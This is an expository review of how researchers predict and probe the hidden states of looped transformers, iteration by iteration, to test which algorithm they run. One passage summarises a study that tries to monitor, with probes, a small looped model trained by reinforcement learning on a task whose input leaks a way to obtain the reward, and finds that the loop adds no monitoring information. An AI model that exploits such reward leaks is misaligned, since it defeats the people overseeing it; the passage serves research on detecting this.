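# Probing looped transformers, iteration by iteration, for the algorithm they are meant to run

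## Looped transformers and the question put to their hidden states

A looped transformer is a neural network that sends its data through the same block of layers several times. An ordinary transformer, the design behind current large language models, sends its data once through a stack of layers that each have their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Looping makes a network deeper without adding weights. It also makes the network resemble a computer program that repeats one instruction until the job is done, and theorists have shown that a looped transformer can run such a program. To find out whether a trained one does, researchers examine its hidden states, the numbers it holds between passes.

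### Hidden states and layers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single digits) and turns each into a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers in small research models and several thousand in language models. The vectors at all positions together make up the hidden state.

A layer changes the hidden state in two steps. Attention first brings information to each position from other positions (earlier ones, in most language models). A feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, so information added by one layer can stay readable many layers later. After the last layer, an output head turns the vector at a position into probabilities for the next token.

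Training usually scores only the network's output probabilities. When a network solves a four-step problem, its hidden state may well hold the results of the first three steps in turn, but training doesn't specify where or in what form, so researchers have to search for them.

### The loop

Write x(0) for the hidden state made from the input tokens, and f for a block of L layers. A looped transformer computes

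x(t) = f(x(t−1)), for t = 1, 2, …, T,

and hands x(T) to the output head. Each application of f is one iteration, and T is the iteration budget. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, write L × T for such a model, so a 4 × 8 model has four layers in its block and applies the block eight times. Its effective depth is 4 times 8, or 32.

The natural comparison is with an untied model of the same effective depth, which has 32 different layers that each run once. Both models perform 32 layer evaluations, so they do about the same amount of arithmetic. In the experiments of Sesodia and colleagues, the looped model has 3.22 million parameters and the untied one has 25.72 million. The untied model can do something quite different at layer 17 than at layer 13. The looped model uses the same weights at both places, so any change in what they do must come from the hidden state or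 from a signal that marks the iteration. Some designs supply that signal. The models in *Inside the Loop*, for example, add a different learned vector to the state before each iteration.

Many looped models also feed the original input back in at every iteration, which is called input injection. The formula then becomes x(t) = f(x(t−1), e), where e is the embedded input. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, explain input injection by comparing it to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each step to determine which way to move. Without injection, the hidden state must hold the input as well as the intermediate results.

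The loop can also cover only part of the network. Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, use a common three-part layout: a prelude of unshared layers embeds the tokens, the shared block refines the state, and a coda of unshared layers predicts the next token. As they raise the number of iterations from two to four to eight, they shrink the shared block to match, which reduces the model's parameters to about 61, 41 and 31 per cent of those of an ordinary model of the same width. A fully looped model has no prelude or coda.

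### From Universal Transformers to Huginn and Ouro

The architecture goes back to *Universal Transformers* (2018), in which Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues tried to fix ordinary transformers' failure at simple tasks that older recurrent networks could do, such as copying a string longer than any seen in training. Like a recurrent network, the Universal Transformer repeats one update, but it updates all positions at once and repeats over depth instead of along the sequence.

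The Universal Transformer also had a halting mechanism that let each position stop after its own number of iterations. On bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories, positions ran for an average of 2.3 iterations when the answer needed one supporting fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three. This was an early hint that the model might work step by step, using extra iterations for extra facts. But the spread was wide (plus or minus 2.2 in the three-fact case), and the number of iterations doesn't show what any of them computed. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts that later work often dropped the halting mechanism and kept only the shared weights.

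Two language models have since scaled looping to billions of parameters. Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn-3.5B on 800 billion tokens. It has two prelude layers, four layers in the recurrent block and two coda layers. At 32 iterations, these eight layers unroll to an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Huginn's loop starts from random noise, and a learned matrix merges the embedded input with the current state at every iteration. The number of iterations varied at random during training, averaging about 32 with occasional much longer runs, so the model never had a fixed number of iterations over which to spread the steps of a calculation.

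*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, which loops its whole stack of layers, with no prelude or coda. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion one. Training began with eight iterations, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so the developers cut the number to four for the rest of the 7.7 trillion tokens. Ouro's output head predicts the next token after every iteration, and an exit gate assigns a probability to stopping there. The training loss weights the errors of all four predictions by those probabilities. Ouro's intermediate states are therefore readable by design in the sense that each should already yield a decent guess at the next token. But a model of this kind could produce decent early guesses at the answer without its states ever containing the result of an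 algorithm's first step.

Zhu and colleagues note that people understand looping in two ways. Some see it as a way to save parameters, and regard the model as just a deep transformer whose layers share weights. Others see each iteration as a further step of reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

### What the theory promises

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) make the best-known argument for the second view in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. It concerns chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They prove that for any ordinary transformer that writes m such steps, one token each, there is a looped transformer that gives the same answer after m iterations. The looped transformer's block needs only a constant number of layers more than the original model.

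The construction adds m blank tokens to the end of the input, one per step, and keeps a counter of the current iteration in the hidden state. At iteration t, the block computes the token that the original model would have written at step t, converts it back into an embedding, and uses attention to move it into the t-th blank. Blanks filled earlier stay as they are, and later iterations overwrite anything written to the blanks that follow. A researcher who inspected the hidden states after iteration t would therefore find the t-th thought in the t-th blank.

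However, the same paper also proves that a one-layer block, looped often enough, can imitate an ordinary stack of different layers. The construction places the weights of all the distinct layers side by side in one very wide layer, and a counter switches on the right set at each iteration, so each iteration does a different job. A small looped model could not do this in full, because the block must be wide enough to hold every distinct layer. But the result shows that sharing weights does not by itself force a network to repeat one operation.

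It is sometimes better for a looped transformer to run several steps of an algorithm in one iteration. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows that, under some conditions on the task, chain of thought needs steps in proportion to the total number of operations, whereas a looped transformer needs iterations in proportion only to the longest sequence of operations that each depend on the one before, because it can do independent operations at the same time.

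All of these are proofs that suitable weights exist, but training can easily fail to find them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, give the example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A transformer of fixed depth can express the solution, yet training rarely finds a version that still works on longer strings. Sesodia and colleagues' untied 32-layer model solved its task in none of five training runs at one learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes) and in four of five at a lower rate, although the architecture could represent a solution in both cases.

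Accuracy also does not show which algorithm a looped model runs. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers. In the best of three runs for each model, a single layer applied once got 0 per cent right, the same kind of layer looped twelve times got 99.6 per cent, and an untied twelve-layer model got 100 per cent. Depth clearly matters for this task, but a looped model could reach 99.6 per cent either by adding step by step or by imitating a twelve-layer stack.

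### Three grades of correspondence

Going further requires a task with known intermediate results, which natural text rarely provides. Sesodia and colleagues use a ring of 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the ring's links in shuffled order, and the question is which node lies a given number of steps from a starting node. In their example, the answer is four steps from node 3, along the route 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9. The reference algorithm, the textbook procedure to compare the model against, follows one link at a time, and the nodes it reaches are the reference states.

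Suppose a looped model allowed four iterations answers this question correctly, and a researcher can decode nodes from its hidden state, usually with a small trained classifier called a probe. The table shows, for four invented cases, the furthest node along the route that the researcher could decode after each iteration.

| What the model does | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
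|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact correspondence | 11 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Constant rate (here two steps per iteration) | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Ordered progress without a constant rate | 3 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Deep untied stack | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The strongest claim is exact correspondence, which means that the state after iteration t holds the result of step t. The chain-of-thought construction achieves this, and people usually mean this when they say that a loop "runs" an algorithm.

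Correspondence at a rate is a weaker claim than exact correspondence. It requires every iteration to advance the computation by the same number of steps, which might be two or one half. The model still repeats one operation, but that operation is larger or smaller than a step of the textbook algorithm. Counting this as a failed case of exact correspondence would be a mistake, because the pace may simply reflect how many iterations the model was given. On running-product tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with as many iterations as items advanced one item per iteration, and models trained with half as many iterations advanced two.

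Ordered progress is weaker still. The nodes become readable in the right sequence and over several iterations, but the model may take extra iterations on the first link and then cover two links at once, as in the third row. On a chain like this one, order alone is rather weak evidence. A network can't follow the link out of node 11 before finding node 11, so any network that follows the chain link by link will tend to show the nodes in order, whether or not its weights repeat.

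The comparison with a deep untied stack therefore needs some care. Such a stack need not line up its intermediate results with multiples of L layers, and it may do nearly all the work near the end. When the untied 32-layer model that learned the ring task at the lower rate was given a four-step question, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four appeared between layers 26 and 30. But when Sesodia and colleagues also graded an untied model's predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24 during training, its nodes emerged gradually, at uneven intervals. An untied stack can thus produce its results late or gradually, so gradual progress does not prove that a model is repeating a single operation.

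A single short chain cannot show how iterations correspond to reasoning steps, because four nodes might match four iterations by chance. Longer chains are a better test. If each iteration performs one step, a model should need 15 iterations for a 15-step question. If the rate is constant, each further iteration should extend the model's reach by the same number of steps. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports a case that fits neither pattern. Among models trained with a fixed number of iterations, the longest chain with a correct final answer reached 15 links at iteration 7, stayed at 15 at iteration 8, and fell to 14 at iterations 9 and 10.

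## Writing down what each candidate algorithm predicts

Before probing a looped transformer, a researcher picks a task with known intermediate values, lists the algorithms that could plausibly solve it, and writes down what each would hold after every iteration. Without these predictions, a partial sum found in a hidden state is hard to interpret, because it isn't clear which algorithms would produce that sum, or after which iteration. Sometimes two algorithms would produce the same values on the chosen inputs. No probe for those values can then distinguish them, and discovering this on paper takes much less work than discovering it by probing.

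Tasks that require an answer at every position suit this purpose. Zhang and colleagues use prefix parity and prefix products, in which the output at position i combines the first i items of the input. The right answer at one position is also an intermediate result for later ones, so the researcher knows what every intermediate value should be.

### Eight bits of parity

At each position in a string of bits, the model must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the correct running parities are 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0.

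A serial method works from left to right, keeping a running parity and adding each bit to it. It might handle one or two positions per iteration.

A doubling scan updates all positions at once. In the first iteration, every position adds its left neighbour's value to its own (modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0), which gives the parity of two bits. In the second, it adds the value from two places to the left, which gives the parity of four bits. In the third, it adds the value from four places to the left, which gives the parity of eight. After iteration t, each position holds the parity of the 2^t bits ending there, or of all the bits up to that point if there are fewer. The first 2^t positions are therefore correct, because they include every bit back to the start of the string.

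The table gives the solved prefix for each method, meaning the unbroken run of positions, counted from the start, whose answers are already correct.

| Method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iterations needed for 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, one position per iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| Serial, two positions per iteration | 2 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Doubling scan | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

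The two-position serial method and the scan agree until iteration 3. On a six-bit string they agree throughout, because both finish at iteration 3. On a 32-bit string they are easy to tell apart, because the serial method takes 16 iterations and the scan takes 5.

The next table shows the value each method predicts at every position, with the solved prefix in bold. We assume that the serial method leaves the input bit unchanged at positions it has not yet reached.

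| After iteration | Serial, two positions per iteration | Doubling scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 1 | **1 1** 1 1 0 1 0 0 | **1 1** 1 0 1 1 1 0 |
| 2 | **1 1 0 1** 0 1 0 0 | **1 1 0 1** 0 1 0 1 |
| 3 | **1 1 0 1 1 0** 0 0 | **1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0** |

After iteration 2, both methods have solved prefixes of the same length, but they differ at position 8. The scan holds a 1 there, the parity of bits 5 to 8. A serial method never computes this value, because it doesn't use the parity of a stretch that begins in the middle of the string. A probe trained to read the parity of the last four bits at position 8 could therefore distinguish the two methods even though their solved prefixes are identical at this iteration.

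In the last row, both columns read the same even though the serial method has not reached positions 7 and 8, because the input bits and the right answers there all happen to be 0. With only two possible values, an unsolved position is right half the time, so on random strings positions 7 and 8 would both look finished in one case out of four. Averaging over many strings fixes this, since solved positions then score close to 100 per cent and unsolved ones close to 50. Tasks with more possible values also help. If the items are rearrangements of five objects, there are 120 possible results, and a blind guess is right once in 120 tries.

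Zhang and colleagues distinguish the methods by convergence time, the first iteration at which the decoded output at a position reaches its final value and keeps it. As the input gets longer, the convergence time of the slowest position grows linearly with length for a serial method and logarithmically for a scan. Requiring the output to keep its value excludes some matches that occur by chance, but not all. In the example, position 7 holds the right answer from the beginning, so it would count as converged before the serial method reached it.

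The predictions depend on how many layers the block has. One layer is enough for a doubling, so a four-layer block could in principle double four times in a single iteration and solve 16 positions. Such a scan would finish an eight-bit input in one iteration. At any block depth, a serial method adds a fixed number of solved positions per iteration, while a scan multiplies the number by a fixed factor. To see this difference in a deep block, the researcher needs long inputs or has to read the state between layers as well as between iterations.

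Some candidate algorithms already exist as programs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives looped programs for parity, copying and addition in *RASP-L*, a small programming language for operations that transformers learn easily. The number of steps in each program depends on the problem. The paper's models train only on the final answer after a suitable number of steps, so the written program is only one candidate for what they learn.

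### Shortcuts of constant depth

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows a much faster solution, in which a single transformer layer computes parity. Attention spreads over all positions up to the current one and counts the 1s in parallel, and the feed-forward network then converts the count into a parity. On the example string the counts are 1 1 2 3 3 4 4 4, and their remainders after division by two are the running parities. All eight positions become correct in the first iteration. The count is the intermediate value to look for, which neither the serial methods nor the scan need.

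If the model counts the ones, its feed-forward network has to learn which counts are odd, so it is likely to fail on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings in which half the bits were ones on average, and accuracy fell as the share of ones in the test strings moved away from a half. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads one item at a time, remained perfectly accurate. So a researcher who suspects a shortcut can test the model on strings made almost entirely of ones before building any probes.

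The theory covers every task in which each input item updates a state with finitely many possible values. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as any solution whose depth grows more slowly than the input length, so the doubling scan counts as one. They prove that a shortcut of logarithmic depth always exists, because a position can hold the combined effect of a stretch of inputs for any starting state, and a network can merge these effects in pairs. Zhang and colleagues reserve "shortcut" for constant-depth solutions, which is more useful when the scan is one of the candidate algorithms.

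Constant depth is possible for tasks that mathematicians call solvable. These break down into simple counters and memory cells that feed into each other in one direction, and a single layer can simulate each of them. For example, the rearrangements of three objects correspond to the flips and rotations of a triangle, and moving a flip past a rotation only reverses the rotation's direction. A network can therefore keep the parity of the flips and a count of the rotations modulo 3, without multiplying anything step by step.

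The rearrangements of five objects do not break down in this way. Liu and colleagues show that if a constant-depth solution of reasonable width worked for inputs of every length, the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ would be equal, and most theorists believe they are different. For inputs that grow without limit, this task should therefore rule out the shortcut and leave the serial method and the scan, but the theorem does not settle whether the shortcut is possible for strings of eight items.

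It also helps to estimate how large a block a fast serial method would need. Processing several items at once is easy for parity, but for five-object rearrangements, a block that looked up the result of three items at once would have to distinguish 120³, or 1,728,000, combinations. Liu and colleagues point out that, in general, the width needed for such chunks grows exponentially with their length unless the block makes some use of the task's structure. A serial rate of three items per iteration on this task would therefore suggest that the block performs several multiplications in succession, at different layers, where the researcher can look for them.

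Ordinary transformers have learned to solve tasks with far fewer layers than the tasks have steps. Liu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 16 layers on strings of 100 items from 19 tasks, including the five-object one. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every task. The researchers did not establish which solution each network had learned.

### Signatures from untied models

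Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, addressed that question for untied models that compose rearrangements of three or five objects. Before they examined any model's internals, they wrote out four methods as rules for what each position should hold after each layer. From each rule they derived a signature, the pattern that probing and patching should show if a model followed that rule.

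The probing signature is the share of positions at which a linear probe decodes the correct running result after each layer. The patching signature comes from two inputs, an original and a copy in which only the first item is changed. The researcher runs the model on the changed input, replaces the states of the first few positions at one layer with those from the original run, and continues the run to the end. If the model outputs the original answer, the information that depends on the first item was in those positions at that layer.

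| Method | What a probe reads as depth increases | How much of the input must go back to its original state |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The correct share grows by the same amount per layer | One more position per layer |
| Parallel (constant depth) | All positions become correct after a fixed number of layers | At first only the changed item, later the whole input |
| Associative (doubling scan) | The correct share doubles per layer | Twice as many positions per layer |
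| Parity-associative | Parity is complete early, while the correct share for the full result doubles per layer | Twice as many positions per layer for half the effect, the whole input for all of it |

The associative rule is the same scan as in the parity example: after layer l, a position holds the product of the last 2^l items. An example with eight items shows its patching signature. After one layer, the final answer depends on the first item through the product at position 2, so the patch has to cover two positions. The relevant product is at position 4 after two layers, and at position 8, the position of the final answer, after three. A patch that stops short of the relevant position doesn't change the answer.

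Li and colleagues added the parity-associative method themselves, as they knew of no earlier proposal for it. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps of two objects produce it. The method computes this parity in a few layers, which rules out half the possible results, and then uses a scan to find the correct one among the rest. The half effect in the last row of the table is an average over two cases. When the original and altered inputs lead to results of the same parity, the model behaves like a plain scan, but when the parities differ, only patching the whole input restores the right answer.

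The tests mainly used Pythia-160M, a small public language model, fine-tuned on sequences of 100 rearrangements. Some of the trained models matched the associative signature and others the parity-associative one, even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel method. Probing and patching always identified the same signature in a given model, which is reassuring because the two techniques can fail for different reasons.

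Li and colleagues call the signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" conditions. A model that doesn't show the associative pattern is not running the associative method, but a model that does show it may be running another method that grows at the same pace.

The signatures in these results also apply to looped models, with "iteration" in place of "layer" and some allowance for blocks of several layers. But a looped model may learn a different algorithm. The untied models had far fewer layers than the 100 items in their input, so they could never have finished with a method that handled one item per layer. A looped model can have as many iterations as there are items, and Zhang and colleagues' trained loops tend to use a serial method on products of this kind.

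### Reachability in a graph

The same exercise works for search problems. Suppose the task is to decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. The simplest parallel form of breadth-first search starts at the first node and, at each iteration, adds every node one link further on. The newly added nodes form the search frontier. After t iterations, the state holds every node within t links of the start.

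Repeated squaring records, for every pair of nodes, whether it has found a route from one to the other. At each iteration it joins any two routes that meet, which doubles the length of the routes it can find. It is called squaring because joining routes amounts to multiplying the matrix of records by itself. On a chain of nodes numbered 0 to 8, breadth-first search from node 0 needs eight iterations to reach node 8, while repeated squaring needs three.

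Repeated squaring also computes an intermediate result comparable to the windowed sum. After one iteration, it has recorded that node 5 leads to node 7 in two links, even though the question concerns node 0. Breadth-first search from node 0 never computes this route separately. A researcher can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by probing for routes between pairs of nodes that the question doesn't ask about.

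Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, prove that a looped transformer can carry out repeated squaring. In their setting, some of the graph's links are in the prompt and the others are stored in the weights, in a fixed matrix A. The state contains a matrix R of zeros and ones that records the known routes, and one iteration computes

R(i+1) = R(i) ∨ R(i)² ∨ A,

where ∨ means "or". Attention joins the routes already in R, and the feed-forward network inserts the stored links. If D is the longest of the shortest paths between connected pairs, every answer is correct after 1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉ iterations, where the brackets mean rounding up (and one iteration is enough when D is 0).

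The proof guarantees that after iteration i the state contains every route of up to 2^(i−1) links, but some longer routes will also be present. If all eight links of a chain are stored in the weights, the first iteration only inserts them, and the longest route in the state is 1, 2, 4 and then 8 links after iterations 1 to 4. If all eight are in the prompt, they are in R from the start, and the longest route is 2, 4 and then 8 links after iterations 1 to 3. A route of two prompt links followed by one stored link appears after iteration 2, when the guarantee covers only two links. The prediction for repeated squaring is therefore a range of lengths for the longest route. Finding a three-link route with a probe after iteration 2 is not evidence against repeated squaring, but finding a five-link route would be.

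The theorem doesn't imply that Ouro works this way. The construction lets every position attend to every other, whereas positions in a language model attend only to earlier ones. It also replaces the usual normalisation with a strict threshold and needs a hidden vector with twice as many entries as there are nodes.

Other constructions double at a different pace. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) solves graph connectivity for n nodes with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. The repeated layers alternate between two sets of intermediate facts, so each doubling takes two layers. A four-layer block built this way would double twice per iteration, and a researcher who expected one doubling would wrongly reject the method as too fast.

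A constant-depth shortcut seems unlikely for this task. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. For sparse graphs, every known method in the relevant setting appears to need a number of rounds that grows at least with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and theorists conjecture that no method can do better. As with the five-object task, the conjecture is about growth with input size, so it does not rule out a fixed-depth solution for small graphs. By the formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a fixed stack of 32 layers is enough for graphs of up to 64 nodes, so an untied network could complete the whole search on the small graphs common in experiments.

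### A breadth-first search with 17 layers

The same algorithm can have very different schedules. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2024) constructs a looped transformer that runs breadth-first search with a 17-layer block, one layer for each step of the rewritten program. The weights work for graphs of different sizes, up to a limit that depends on numerical precision.

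Each pass through this block examines one entry in the program's list of node priorities. The program has to go through the whole list to find the lowest priority before it can visit the next node, and until then, flags prevent the rest of the program from changing the search results. On a connected graph of 16 nodes, it would therefore take about 16 passes to visit one node and about 256 to visit them all, so one pass does not correspond to one level of the search. Zhu and colleagues' repeated squaring needs at most five iterations on a graph of that size.

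A probe for the nodes reached so far would therefore show no change for 15 passes and then several new nodes at once. With the simple parallel version, which advances the whole frontier by one link per iteration, the probe would show steady growth. Both are breadth-first search, so the name alone doesn't tell the researcher which pattern to expect. The researcher also has no reason to expect a trained block of four layers to follow a schedule whose designers divided it into 17 steps to suit their own program. A block that doesn't match that schedule may still be advancing a frontier.

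Back de Luca and Fountoulakis doubt that training would find their weights. The program depends on sharp if-else decisions, which a network can approximate only with very steep functions, and this makes the region of good weights extremely narrow. In one test, they set the weights of a single if-else component to the correct values plus random noise of about one ten-millionth, then trained it with several methods. None recovered the correct weights. They suspect that networks that generalise well on such tasks may use algorithms without conditional branching. If they are right, a list of candidates taken only from textbooks could leave out the algorithm the model runs.

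## Reading the state after each iteration and testing whether it is used

After writing down the predictions, a researcher can measure what a trained model holds after each iteration. Probing shows whether a given value can be decoded from a hidden state. A probe alone is not enough, because a network can carry a value that has no effect on its output. Activation patching, which swaps states between runs, shows whether the answer depends on that state.

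### Fitting the probes

A linear probe multiplies a hidden vector by a matrix of trained weights to get one score for each possible value, and predicts the value with the highest score. Sesodia and colleagues' ring task has 16 nodes and their models use vectors of 256 numbers, so each probe has about 4,100 weights.

The researcher first decides which token to read. Sesodia and colleagues chose the space after the question mark, because the model predicts the first digit of its answer from the vector there. But intermediate results may be stored at other tokens. In the chain-of-thought construction described earlier, each thought has its own blank token, so a probe at one fixed position would miss most of the thoughts.

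Reading the state after every layer is best, because reading only at the ends of iterations can hide the order of events. A 4 × 8 model provides 33 states, one for the embedded input and one after each of its 32 layer evaluations. If one node first becomes readable after evaluation 10 and the next after evaluation 12, both within the third iteration, a researcher who read only at the end of that iteration would see them appear together. The researcher could not then tell whether the block follows two links in succession or jumps two links at once.

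The researcher trains a separate probe for every depth and every reference state. A four-step question has three intermediate nodes and an answer, so it requires 33 × 4 = 132 probes.

The researcher next has to decide how to divide the data into training and test sets. Each prompt in the ring task describes one ring and asks five questions about it. Dividing the questions at random would put most rings in both sets, and a probe could then gain accuracy by recognising rings from its training. Sesodia and colleagues therefore trained their main probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. With 16 nodes there are more than a trillion possible rings, so a new prompt practically never repeats an old one. With six nodes there are only 120, and nearly all of them would appear in both sets if 5,000 random prompts were divided this way. For tasks this small, the researcher has to assign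 each ring, with all its prompts, to only one of the two sets.

A probe is scored by its selectivity, which is its test accuracy minus that of a second probe trained on the same states with shuffled labels. If the real probe predicts the right node for 90 per cent of the test questions and the shuffled-label probe does so for 7 per cent, the selectivity is 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83. Sesodia and colleagues count a node as decodable when its selectivity is at least 0.5, and call the first depth at which this happens its onset.

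That threshold suits a task with 16 nodes, where a perfect probe has a selectivity of about 0.94, but not parity. A shuffled probe for a single bit is right half the time, so even a perfect probe barely reaches 0.5. Any threshold also reduces a gradual rise to a single onset layer. If selectivity rises from 0.10 to 0.48 in one layer and to 0.52 in the next, the onset falls on the second layer, although most of the change came in the first. Plotting selectivity at every depth avoids this.

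### What the controls rule out

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity because a probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the hidden state. If a state held only the current node and the links of the ring, a large enough probe could follow the next link itself, and the researcher would wrongly credit the looped model with that step. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, so linear probes are a good place to start.

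If the researcher shuffles the labels across all questions, the states have no connection to their labels, so the control probe stays close to chance on new questions however powerful it is. In the experiments of Sesodia and colleagues, its accuracy never exceeded 0.19, where chance is 0.06. This control detects accuracy that comes only from uneven labels. If one node were the answer to 40 per cent of the questions, both probes could reach 40 per cent by always predicting it, and the selectivity would be zero. But the control does little to detect a probe that does the computation itself, because such a probe would succeed on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones.

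Another kind of control gives each type of input a fixed random label, which a powerful probe can memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a problem with this. When it gave every distinct word a random part of speech, one kind of probe learned these labels with 74 per cent accuracy, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. The probe's power explains only part of this accuracy, because a hidden state that identifies the word already contains much of what the random labels require. On the ring task, if a control renamed the 16 nodes at random, the new names would be exactly as easy to decode as the original ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, would be zero however clearly the model stored the nodes.

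Shuffling labels within groups can rule out a more specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one language model and 0.26 on another. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

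In a looped model, a probe can score well by reading the iteration number instead of the algorithm's progress. Suppose a researcher trains one probe on the states from all iterations to read whether a search has reached its target. The answer is "yes" more often in late iterations, and many models add a signal that marks the iteration. Shuffling the labels within each iteration would show how much the probe reads beyond that signal.

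Researchers can also probe an untrained model of the same design to check whether a probe's success depends on training. Even with random weights, attention mixes information from other tokens into the probed position, and a probe might find the value there. On an untrained 4 × 8 model, the probes of Sesodia and colleagues stayed within 0.008 of chance at every depth they read, so their results on trained models came from what those models had learned.

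The remaining control applies a probe to the embedded input, before any iteration has run. If that probe succeeds too, the value was available from the start. The probe should receive the embeddings of the whole prompt, because the space after the question mark has the same embedding in every prompt. A probe restricted to that position would fail even if the answer appeared elsewhere in the prompt.

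*When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima, listed for ICML 2026) shows what can go wrong without this control. Fatima wanted to know whether probes could monitor a model that reasons in its hidden states and so leaves no written chain of thought to inspect. The model was a looped transformer with 2.3 million parameters, trained with reinforcement learning on a task in which the input could leak a way to get the reward.

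Linear probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 at every depth of the loop, but probes on the model from before reinforcement learning and probes on the input embedding alone also reached 1.0. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak reached 0.99. Fatima concludes that, for this kind of exploit and architecture, the loop adds no monitoring information to what the input provides.

A shuffled-label control would probably not have revealed this, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. That may well be true of Fatima's model, whose states did encode the leak, but the probes gave no evidence that any iteration had computed something new.

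### Probes on in-context regression

*Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early study that probed a looped transformer iteration by iteration. Its prompts contain up to 40 examples, each pairing a vector x of 20 numbers with a value y. The value is a weighted sum of the 20 numbers, and the weights w change from prompt to prompt. To predict y for a new x, the model has to work out w from the examples, a task known as in-context regression.

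If the rows of a matrix X hold the example vectors and y holds their values, the least-squares formula gives the weights directly, as long as there are enough examples:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Gradient descent finds them in small steps instead. It starts from w(0) = 0 and repeats

w(t+1) = w(t) + ηXᵀ(y − Xw(t)),

where η is the step size. The first step is therefore Xᵀy times η.

Yang and colleagues probed for two quantities, Xᵀy and the least-squares weights. Their looped model applied a single layer 30 times. Each probe took a learned weighted average of the vectors at all positions and passed it through a neural network with 64 hidden units. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, both quantities were easiest to decode around the tenth layer and then became harder. In the looped model, decoding improved steadily over the iterations.

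The control task used probes trained on prompts in which every weight was 1. These probes could learn about X, but their training did not require them to infer w. On prompts with random weights, they made larger errors than the real probes, so the real probes did use what the model had inferred from the examples. The control is not very demanding, though, because the random weights have mean 0 and variance 1. A probe that had learned to always answer 1 would have an expected squared error of 2 per weight (given at least 20 examples), while always answering 0 would give an error of 1.

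The results show gradual refinement but do not identify the algorithm. Gradient descent and the least-squares formula both use Xᵀy, and any method that works ends with the least-squares weights. A more informative probe target would be w(5), gradient descent's estimate after five steps, because a different solver would not produce it at the same stage. Training also encouraged the refinement directly, because the loss covered the model's predictions over about the last 15 iterations, whereas the ring models had a loss only on the final output.

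A model's hidden states don't always become easier to decode as its performance improves. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) studied a looped language model whose written checks became more accurate with more iterations, while linear probes on its hidden states slowly got worse.

Yang and colleagues doubt that their model learned a general algorithm. It did worse than the ordinary transformer when they multiplied the inputs by three. But this failure does not rule out gradient descent with a fixed step size, because tripling the inputs makes XᵀX nine times larger. A step that used to remove half of the error in some direction would now subtract 4.5 times the error, so the estimate would overshoot and get worse with every step.

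### Gradient descent or a faster solver

Other researchers have tried to identify the solver by comparing how fast it progresses with how fast known methods do. The main alternative to gradient descent is Newton's method, which in this setting improves an estimate of the inverse of XᵀX and squares the remaining error at each iteration. The table shows the error left in one direction of w, assuming that each gradient step removes a tenth of the remaining error and that Newton's method starts from an error of 0.9.

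| Method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Newton's method | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Five Newton iterations achieve as much as 32 gradient steps, much as a doubling scan overtakes a serial method on parity.

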